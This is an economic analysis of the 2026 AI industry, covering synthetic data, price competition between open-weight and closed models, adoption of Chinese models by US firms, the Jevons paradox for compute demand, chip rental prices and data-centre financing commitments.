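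Epoch AI says that generating training data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, which is extreme among published models. Developers can also generate environments, as Moonshot did when it used models to create the tools, tasks and marking criteria for Kimi K2's post-training. Even suppliers of human expertise need a lot of compute. Mercor says it spends three times as much on inference as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, although the salaries presumably exclude what it pays its contractors.

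Synthetic data returns some of the advantage to compute-rich developers because they can generate more candidate answers and often have the best teacher models. The effect is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can discard wrong answers. In law or advertising, a developer with unlimited chips would still need someone to decide which answers are good. Stanford HAI finds that synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pre-training. Compute-poor developers can also generate data with open-weight models or by distilling a rival's model.

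Automated AI researchers could eventually speed up the search for better data. *pretraining progress is mostly data* cites Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements were the kind an automated researcher could find by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. Those comparisons would take compute, though each could be small.

### Evidence that would settle it

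The most direct evidence would come from repeating Millidge's experiment at the frontier with private data. A lagging company would train on a leader's data while keeping its own methods and the same number of chips. If that closed most of the gap between them, data was the main cause of the gap. Only the companies could run this test, and they have little reason to share the data or the result.

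Outsiders could test this by looking for a company that has few chips but unusually good records of some kind of work, such as accounting, and that beats much richer rivals at that work on unpublished tests. They could also check whether the leading companies are furthest ahead in the fields where they have exclusive records. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have done poorly on CAISI's private programming test because OpenAI's records of programmers at work gave OpenAI an advantage, but it could equally be because DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests.

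If exclusive data decided who led, developers would pay much more for sole rights than for a copy their rivals could also buy. 虎嗅网 has heard of such deals in China, but not how much extra the buyers paid.

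## Does power go to whoever reaches the users?

Users bring a company money as well as data, and a company that already has them may not need the best model if models become commodities, which buyers choose by price because they don't care who made them. Suppose two companies sell equally good models for $5 per million tokens, and running either model costs $1. Each can take the other's customers by charging slightly less, so the price falls until it is close to $1, leaving almost nothing to put towards training the next model. Profit then goes to whoever controls something that customers need and competitors can't easily copy, such as a phone, workplace software, an established customer base, or the chips that run the models.

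In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, who works at Italy's central bank, expects open-weight models to redistribute profits without eliminating them, as open-source software did. Free web-server programs helped create the commercial internet, which increased demand for databases and cloud computing that companies could still charge for. Microsoft was openly hostile to Linux, the free operating system, but later supported it on its own cloud service.

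Investors seemed to agree when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. Within two days, shares in Zhipu fell 35% and those in MiniMax 17%. Both companies depend on selling models. Alibaba and Tencent also make models but have many other businesses and customers, and their shares fell only about 1%. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia's shares had fallen most, by 17%, because investors thought cheap training would reduce demand for chips. Taboga warns that other news also moved prices on those days, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran in July 2026.

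### Do buyers treat models as interchangeable?

Some prices have fallen as the commodity argument predicts. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 dropped about a thousandfold in two years. Their main data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to any of several hundred models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but that flagship prices followed no steady trend.

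Competition has also increased. Du measures it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and five equal companies score 2,000 (5 × 20²). The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly equivalent to going from two equal competitors to five.

Yet in 2025, buyers did not treat cheap and expensive models as interchangeable. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, but they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens that December. Makers of closed models usually kept a model at its launch price for as long as they sold it.

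Buyers don't treat the same model from different hosts as interchangeable. Any company with enough chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, and more than 20 companies host some of the popular ones. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price by 1% gains only slightly more than 1% in usage, at least in the short run. If only price mattered, the cheapest host would get almost all the business. Hosts also differ in speed and reliability, and Taboga argues that customers buy a whole service, including the software around the model, connections to other tools, and a supplier they can hold to a contract.

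Cheap models became much more popular in 2026. In January, Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index and cost a quarter as much, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The table shows Taboga's estimates of weekly use on OpenRouter. The four American companies are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from the four American companies (trillion tokens) | Their share |
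|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

In the six months to July 2026, use of the four companies' closed models nearly tripled, while use of all other models grew almost sixteenfold. Chinese models handled about 60% of the tokens used by American companies on OpenRouter in July, according to a Bloomberg figure in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). One start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

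The four companies lost less business than their share of tokens suggests, because cheap tokens bring in little money. A study Taboga cites found that average prices in 2025 were $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. If all the other models were open, the four companies' 23% of tokens would have brought them about 70% of the money at those prices.

OpenRouter is also an unusual market. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes its customers as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability. They are mostly software developers who want to be able to switch. The data excludes large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

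Spending records from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, give a very different picture. Fortune's Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that in July 2026 only 6.1% of the businesses that paid for AI used platforms offering open-weight and Chinese models. Anthropic had 43.5% of businesses as customers and OpenAI had 39.7%. In June, 96.4% of the platforms' customers also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. The platforms' customers spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, compared with $10.59 for all businesses that paid for AI. Most of them were apparently using cheap models alongside expensive ones, not as replacements.

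Businesses switch more readily between the leading American models. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time among Ramp's customers, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* warned that OpenAI's coding tool did the same tasks more cheaply and that switching cost very little. In the spending data, the leading American companies are close substitutes, while cheaper models have taken over particular tasks.

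Many of those tasks don't need the best model. Although many considered Claude Fable 5 the most capable model on sale, it accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent there, according to Ramp's data. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks its price had reached the limit of what businesses would pay when a cheaper model was good enough.

### Chinese models in American companies

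Ramp's figures miss companies that download a model and run it themselves. Two US House committees, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, spent seven months investigating such use and published their findings in November 2026. They examined Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but that much of this use is hard to trace.

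The committees found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. They also found that no American open-weight model matched that combination. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes what the companies did with them:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls.
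- DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a model from Moonshot. The public found out only when an independent developer identified it.

Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, but there are other examples. According to Nolan, Thomson Reuters adapted a Qwen model to review documents, a task it had previously used Claude for. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, trained its own model on top of Kimi K3 and says the result beats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Harvey had customers and legal expertise, and it could get the expensive pre-training for free.

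These cases fit the commodity argument well, because the companies with customers got most of the benefit. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. Open weights help a developer that is short of chips, because its users supply the chips to run the model. But free downloads bring in no revenue to buy more chips, and they give the developer no records of how people use the model.

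Chinese developers have started to ask for money. The committees report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Nolan reports that Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3-related services on their clouds, though talks were at an early stage in August.

The committees' chairmen compare the situation to Huawei's cheap telephone equipment, which American carriers installed and Congress later paid billions to remove. They argue that models are even harder to trace than equipment because companies adapt and rename them. DoorDash's experience only partly supports the comparison. It estimated that one model, embedded in a larger system, would take six months to replace, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A company can also keep using a model it has downloaded if the developer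 changes the terms for newer versions, so the developer has less power over it than a supplier that runs the model itself.

The chairmen want American developers to offer better open-weight models and want to keep Chinese ones out of federal contract work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. Wider restrictions could strengthen the leading closed developers, an objection nearly 200 American start-ups raised in July, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. Anthropic, which would gain from less competition, said it opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on a model's capability and risk of misuse.

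### Users and revenue

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. In October Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, and Meta said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its Muse agent in six weeks. These figures measure different things, since a monthly count includes people who opened the app once, and people who set up an account may never have come back. Muse grew quickly for a new product, but Meta already had billions of people on its other apps, and most of them did not immediately sign up.

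Anthropic reaches far fewer consumers, yet its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. To earn that much in a quarter from $20 monthly subscriptions, a company would need 283 million subscribers. Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses, which suggests that buyers still pay for capability. DeepSeek, whose models are much cheaper, had revenue of about $71 million in the first seven months of the year, according to a report that Nolan cites.

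Capability is only part of the explanation. Anthropic also has a popular coding tool, Claude Code, and reaches many businesses through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Fable 5, the best model, made up a small share of sales, which shows that most customers were paying for less capable models. They may have been paying for reliability, or for tools they had already set up.

Despite its revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Meanwhile, Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled to $96 billion, nearly six times Anthropic's. By the commodity argument, profit should go to whoever controls something scarce, and chips were in shorter supply than customers in 2026.

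Apple has plenty of users and money but no leading model, and it relies on Google's. It has more than two billion active devices, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. In January, Apple and Google (2026) announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini, saying that Apple had chosen Google's technology as the "most capable foundation". In late November, Apple's voice assistant Siri still depended on Gemini, according to The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool*.

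Apple's choice shows that having users wasn't enough to produce a good model, and that Apple cared about quality. The reported price suggests that Apple had the stronger bargaining position. The companies did not disclose the terms, but Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites an earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. That is roughly 50 cents per device and less than six days of Anthropic's revenue. Apple also kept its direct relationship with customers, since its AI features still run on its own devices and servers. If another developer offers a better model when the agreement ends, Apple can switch without asking its customers to change anything.

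### How users pay for chips

Every answer to a user takes compute, but a paying user can also finance more of it. Suppose a company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, is m. If chips make up nearly all of that cost, each chip that serves customers pays for itself and for this many more:

additional chips = m / (1 − m)

The company in the example at the start of this section charged $5 for tokens that cost $1 to produce. At that 80% margin, the profit from each chip serving customers could pay for four more to train models or run experiments. If competition cut the price to $1.25, the margin would drop to 20%, and the profit from four chips serving customers would pay for only one more. In practice the company could afford even fewer chips for training and experiments, because it also has to pay for staff and data.

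Price competition therefore hurts developers most when they depend on selling models. Google and Meta can pay for chips with advertising revenue even if they earn nothing from AI. Investors can also cover the cost for a while, and DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion from them in August 2026.

DeepSeek's accounts show how much profit depends on whether users pay. Its gross margin was 82.9% on the access it sells to software developers, which means the price was nearly six times the cost. That is far above commodity pricing, even though anyone can download DeepSeek's models and compete. DeepSeek may have lower costs than other hosts, since it designed its models to run cheaply. Its margin for the whole company was only 44.6%, presumably in part because of its free chatbot. By the formula, the profit from each chip that serves customers pays for 4.8 more chips at the developer margin, but only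 0.8 at the company-wide margin.

Chinese companies still compete hard for users who pay nothing. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu promoted their chatbots during the 2026 Spring Festival with gifts of money and appearances on the holiday's main television show. Tencent's chatbot, Yuanbao, passed 50 million daily users. A company may hope to charge these users later or show them advertisements, but until then each new user adds to its need for chips without bringing in revenue.

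The cycle stops if a company attracts customers faster than it can get chips, as Moonshot and Anthropic did in 2026. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* lists compute shortages and rising costs among the threats to Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. A rival with a slightly worse model and spare chips could win the customers that Anthropic can't serve.

Google is in the best position to keep the cycle going. It reaches people through its search engine, Android, the Gemini app and other companies' devices, including Apple's and Samsung's. It also designs its own AI chips and owns one of the largest stocks of compute. It can put a new model in front of a billion people without buying advertisements or renting a server. Even so, it has agreed to rent chips from SpaceX. Having both users and chips gives Google a steady source of money and computing power, but doesn't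 guarantee it the best model. Anthropic, which rents most of its compute, set the ECI record in November 2026.

Luong argues that widespread use of AI could help China in a way that depends less on chips. Cheap open models let Chinese factories and logistics companies adopt AI, and their machines then produce data that American developers can't easily get. Export controls focus on the chips used for training, so they do little to stop this. The advantage would probably be greatest in robotics and manufacturing, where specialised data matters most.

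### Market power and dangerous capability

A company can have great market power without having the most dangerous model, and the reverse is also possible. Zhipu lost a third of its stock market value when K3 came out, because investors thought Zhipu's customers could easily switch. Two months later, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. The House Homeland Security Committee compares the model's ability to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone could download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute, regardless of how many customers Zhipu has.

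Market power gives a company a different kind of control. A developer that runs its own model can raise the price, change how the model behaves, or cut people off. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 worldwide in the summer of 2026 because every user depended on servers it controlled, whereas Moonshot can't disable the copies of K3 that other companies have downloaded. Apple could remove Gemini from two billion devices, but that wouldn't make Gemini less capable or stop Google from using it elsewhere.

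Users matter least when a developer keeps a capability to itself. If an unreleased model could greatly speed up AI research or find weaknesses in other countries' computer systems, its developer could gain a decisive advantage without any customers for that model. The developer would still need chips, though, and most developers pay for chips with money from customers or from investors who expect customers later.

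## Does cheaper AI reduce the demand for compute?

If better algorithms let a company serve its customers with a tenth of the chips, it could give up the rest, and compute would matter less as a source of power. Investors feared something like this when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded by citing the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently may lead people to use more of it.

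In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently increases the demand for it. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they burned per ton of iron to less than a third, yet their total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Their output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. Lower prices brought in many new buyers, although railway building would have increased demand for iron anyway.

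The paradox is not a law. Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI soon after R1 came out, pointed out that most studies of modern energy use find that efficiency lowers total consumption. Drivers of more economical cars do drive a little more, but not enough to use up the fuel they save. With water, greater efficiency has often increased consumption. (This Barnett is not the one who catalogued pre-training methods.)

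### When efficiency raises consumption

The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. If e is 2, a 1% price cut makes them buy about 2% more. Suppose e is constant, chips are available at a fixed price, and the price of an AI service is proportional to the compute it takes. If efficiency rises by a factor g, the price falls by the same factor and customers buy g^e times as much. Each unit of service now takes only 1/g as much compute, so

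change in compute used = g^e / g = g^(e−1)

Compute use rises if e is above 1 and falls if e is below 1.

The world can't quickly produce more chips. If their number is fixed, a gain in efficiency changes their rent instead. The chips produce g times as much output, and customers buy all of it only if its price falls by a factor of g^(1/e). Each chip then earns g^(1−1/e) times as much as before. The table shows both cases for a tenfold gain in efficiency.

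| Elasticity e | Compute used, if chips are plentiful | Rent per chip, if their number is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | half as much | 63% lower |
| 1 | no change | no change |
| 1.3 | twice as much | 70% higher |

The formula doesn't cover price cuts that a developer makes by accepting a smaller profit. Each token still takes as much compute as before, so any extra usage increases the demand for chips, whatever the elasticity.

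### Barnett's argument

Barnett thinks efficiency will increase spending on AI compute. Better methods raise the performance a developer can expect from a large training run, which makes the run a better investment. Cheaper services also lead customers to buy more AI, especially where it can replace other things they pay for, such as human labour. He expects the methods in DeepSeek-V3 to work in very large runs too, which would give the richest developers a reason to buy more chips. Distillation gives them less reason to do so, because it mostly helps others match performance that somebody has already achieved.

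His main evidence is that spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms became severalfold more efficient each year. Spending has kept growing since he wrote. The largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, according to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

This record shows that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, but it doesn't prove that efficiency caused the increase. Developers also bought chips because larger models were better, ChatGPT had attracted hundreds of millions of users, and investors expected large profits. Higher spending may also have partly caused the efficiency gains, since a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. Nobody knows how much developers would have spent if algorithms hadn't improved.

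The history of ordinary computing suggests that demand for compute may not keep growing as AI gets cheaper. The cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. For decades people responded by spending more, and computers went from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. After the dot-com crash the share shrank, even though computers kept getting cheaper, and by early 2025 it was about 0.6%. Barnett suggests that the market had become saturated, since most people who have a phone have little use for a second one.

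AI could follow the same path if it stayed at the level of the chatbots of early 2025. Once nearly everyone had a good model for routine tasks, halving the compute behind each answer would mostly reduce the number of chips the world needed. Barnett thinks AI is different because it may eventually do most of the work that people do. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, so if businesses spent as much on compute as they now spend on staff, computing's share of GDP would grow a hundredfold.

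The last step in that argument is less certain than the rest. A business might be willing to pay as much for an AI worker as for a human, but it could pay less if several suppliers competed. Spending on compute would approach the wage bill only if AI labour stayed scarce, or if businesses used it to do far more work than people do today.

### How customers respond to lower prices

Elasticity is hard to measure because the best models tend to be expensive and popular, which makes customers look indifferent to price. Demirer and colleagues dealt with this by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model on OpenRouter. Because quality is then nearly constant, differences in usage should mostly reflect price, speed and reliability.

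The estimated elasticity was 0.55 without adjusting for differences between models. Comparing hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08, and also adjusting for lasting differences between hosts raised it to 1.11. If 1.11 were the elasticity of the whole market, a tenfold gain in efficiency would increase compute use by 29%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 1.54, so the same gain could cut compute use in half or more than triple it.

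Elasticity for the market as a whole is also probably lower than 1.11. A host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts, which adds nothing to total demand. OpenRouter can also choose a host for the customer, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from its software rather than from customers. Demirer and colleagues therefore interpret their results as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run. They say the effect could be larger over several years, because companies take time to decide where to use AI.

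Comparing hosts also misses customers who spend their savings on a better model. OpenRouter's customers paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025, even though the price of any given level of quality kept falling. The typical token came from an increasingly capable model. Customers who upgrade like this may need at least as many chips as before, even if they send no more requests.

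### Demand for tokens in 2026

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the world's demand for tokens with the number its chips could produce. It estimates supply as if all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute, were running Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Either arithmetic speed or memory speed can limit how fast a chip runs a model, so the calculation includes both, and Epoch AI adjusted it to match 111 tests on real hardware.

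The answer depends heavily on how much text the model has to read before it replies.

| Input per request (for 1,000 tokens of output) | Output the chips could produce |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion tokens a second |
| 25,000 tokens (a typical coding agent) | 6 billion tokens a second |
| 128,000 tokens (a long coding session) | 500 million tokens a second |

People who switch from a chatbot to a coding agent use more compute, so counting users underestimates the strain on supply. If all the software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta do, they alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The available chips might not be able to meet that demand at the longest input lengths.

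Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, while token processing has grown about tenfold a year, both at Google and across the industry. At those rates, demand nearly triples relative to supply each year, and a fourfold surplus of chips would disappear in about 15 months.

However, a token from a small model takes much less compute than one from a large model, and nobody outside the companies knows which kind accounts for the growth in tokens. If smaller models and better software cut the compute per token by two-thirds each year, a tenfold annual increase in tokens would take only 3.3 times as much compute, and supply would keep up. Epoch AI acknowledges that its measures of demand are imperfect for this reason, and because prices changed over the same period.

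### What chips cost to rent

Chip rents are better evidence of scarcity because they reflect what people will pay for a chip after all the improvements in software. Epoch AI estimated that rents rose about 30% in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a similar increase for the H100, with one-year contracts rising from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Chips available without a long contract had sold out. Rents on older chips like the H100 normally fall as better ones arrive.

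Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reports that several frontier developers told him that spring they might have bought too little compute. A few months earlier, people had worried that developers had bought too much. OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, to free chips for other work.

By November, the price of AI was falling while chip rents were rising. *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the average price of a token fell 39% in a month, so spending rose only 8%, compared with 40% the month before. Meanwhile, rents rose 4.4% for Nvidia's A100, 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the B200. The article gives no source for these figures, but *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes the same divergence over the whole year, using data from Ramp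 and from Silicon Data, which tracks chip prices.

The elasticity of about 1.2 implied by the November figures is unreliable. Usage was already growing quickly, and the average price fell partly because customers moved to cheap models from Tencent and DeepSeek.

Phillips argues that the Jevons paradox offers little comfort to investors, who care about revenue rather than the number of tokens. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told him that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model now did much of their work. Slower spending doesn't necessarily mean less demand for chips, though. Phillips attributes the lower prices partly to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and such cuts reduce what a developer earns from each token without reducing the compute needed to produce it. When token prices fall and chip rents rise, developers have less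 money left for research, even if their chips are busy.

There were also signs of a surplus. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described an excess of supply that had appeared within weeks. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said that some start-ups were quietly trying to pass on rented servers they no longer needed. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, wrote that Anthropic was handing chips back and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwells from $15.50 to about $11.

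These reports and the rising averages could both be accurate. SpaceX's reduced rent was still well above the $7 or so that a Blackwell B300 cost elsewhere, so the company may just have lost an unusually high premium. A monthly average could also miss a fall that began only in the last weeks of November. The evidence points to a real shortage for most of 2026, but the shortage may not last.

### Who gets the chips

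A shortage makes chips more valuable but doesn't determine who will own or rent them. On an open market, they go to whoever can pay the most. Epoch AI expects developers in a shortage to reserve their largest models for work that justifies a high price, such as programming, and everyone else to use smaller ones. Long contracts also protect customers who signed early. SemiAnalysis found that customers who already had chips in early 2026 would not give them up even after prices rose.

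Growing demand could concentrate compute in a few companies or spread it across many. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Demand for open-weight models works against this concentration, because any company with chips can serve them.

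Governments can also change who gets chips, whatever the level of demand. Parekh thinks the new American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres may leave more capacity for Anthropic and OpenAI in the short term. American developers would then control more compute, even though demand had not grown.

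## What do gigawatt data centres show about returns to scale?

Developers compete for existing chips and also promise to pay for unfinished data centres. They usually give the size of these projects in gigawatts, the electric power available to the equipment. San Diego uses about 0.8 gigawatts on average. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* puts the company's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold in those two years by Epoch AI's estimate.

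Anthropic started out spending less on compute than OpenAI, but its spending is growing faster. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the construction. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year. In May, Epoch AI expected all AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

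The largest operating site by power is New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its capacity in November at 1.04 gigawatts, compared with 0.95 for SpaceX's Colossus 2 and 0.82 for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. These estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the order could be wrong. Colossus 2 is the largest by computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). It has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

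Anthropic also reported about $895 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, in a securities filing of 2 November 2026. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The company expects to incur about half of the total by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

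### The argument from spending

Economists often infer what people believe from how they spend their money. The argument for AI is that leading developers know better than outsiders whether more compute will pay off, because they have run scaling experiments that they don't publish. If the returns were about to run out, these companies would be the first to notice, and they would not sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

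OpenAI's own figures add some evidence. Its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, tripling each year along with its computing capacity. OpenAI believes it would have won customers faster with more compute, which it calls "the scarcest resource in AI".

Returns to scale are constant if doubling the inputs doubles the output, and diminishing if the output grows by less. OpenAI earned about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years, which looks like constant returns. But revenue per H100-equivalent fell by about 40%, from roughly $19,000 to $11,500. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a given amount of computing power also gets about 40% cheaper over two years. OpenAI's revenue therefore roughly kept pace with the cost of its compute.

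Revenue growth could instead be causing the growth in compute. A company whose revenue triples can afford to rent three times as much capacity, whatever brought in the customers. OpenAI also has to justify its spending to investors, which gives it a reason to present compute as the cause of its revenue growth.

### Customers or research?

A developer might buy chips to meet customer demand, even if it expects no benefit from training larger models. Its split of compute between research and inference is the best evidence of why it is buying. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after using more for research in 2024, so at least part of the compute it added in 2025 was for serving users.

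Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). Most of that went to research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, or about 27% of the total (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), down from about 40% in 2025 on Epoch AI's figures, which come from press reports. The share fell even though Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025.

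The third quarter may have been different. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in that quarter, about half of its compute spending, on expensive short-term capacity, which it buys when demand exceeds its long-term supply. Research could also have caused some of the shortage, but it is easier to delay research than to keep customers waiting.

Developers can spend heavily on research without planning gigantic training runs. Epoch AI (2026) expects the finished Colossus 2 to have the computing power of 1.8 million H100s and to cost $58 billion. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second for each H100, the whole site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most Claude models of 2026 took to train, in about 38 hours. A 90-day run on the whole site would use nearly 60 times as much compute.

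Companies may want such runs later, but they already use more compute for other research, especially experiments, than for final training runs. Their spending is therefore better evidence that they expect a return on research compute as a whole than that they expect a return on larger final runs.

### Fear of falling behind

Competition can make companies buy chips that don't benefit them as a group. Suppose two developers share $100 billion of yearly profit equally, and either can spend $10 billion on extra chips. If only one buys them, it takes 70% of the profit. Whatever the other does, buying raises a developer's share by $20 billion before the $10 billion cost of the chips, so both buy. They still share the profit equally, but each has $10 billion less than if neither had bought.

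EconoTimes reports that Dario Amodei described this kind of pressure at a conference in December 2025. Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it could meet its obligations if demand was weak. A company acting only out of fear of losing customers would have been less cautious, although Amodei had an interest in reassuring lenders.

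Developers who buy chips for fear of falling behind still believe that compute matters in some way. Those in the example buy chips because the one with fewer would lose customers. This supports the claim that compute affects rank, but not the claim that AI becomes more valuable overall as everyone buys more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. A developer would order the same chips whether it was motivated by fear of falling behind or by belief in compute.

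### Whose money is it?

Spending on gigawatt data centres is the strongest evidence of returns to scale when developers risk their own money. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta largely do, since capital spending now consumes most of their operating profits. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft can profit without any insight into scaling, as long as customers rent their chips.

Anthropic relies more on other people's money. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. Its commitments were nearly seven times its cash, so it will have to pay for most of them out of future revenue. If that revenue doesn't arrive, its suppliers and their lenders will share the loss.

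Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind one part of Anthropic's expansion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the chipmaker Broadcom will cover most losses on $30 billion of the loans. Other investors lent about $15.2 billion to build five data centres. Fluidstack rents these and supplies the space to Anthropic, and Google promised to cover part of the rent if Fluidstack defaults. Both Broadcom and Google benefit when Anthropic uses more TPUs.

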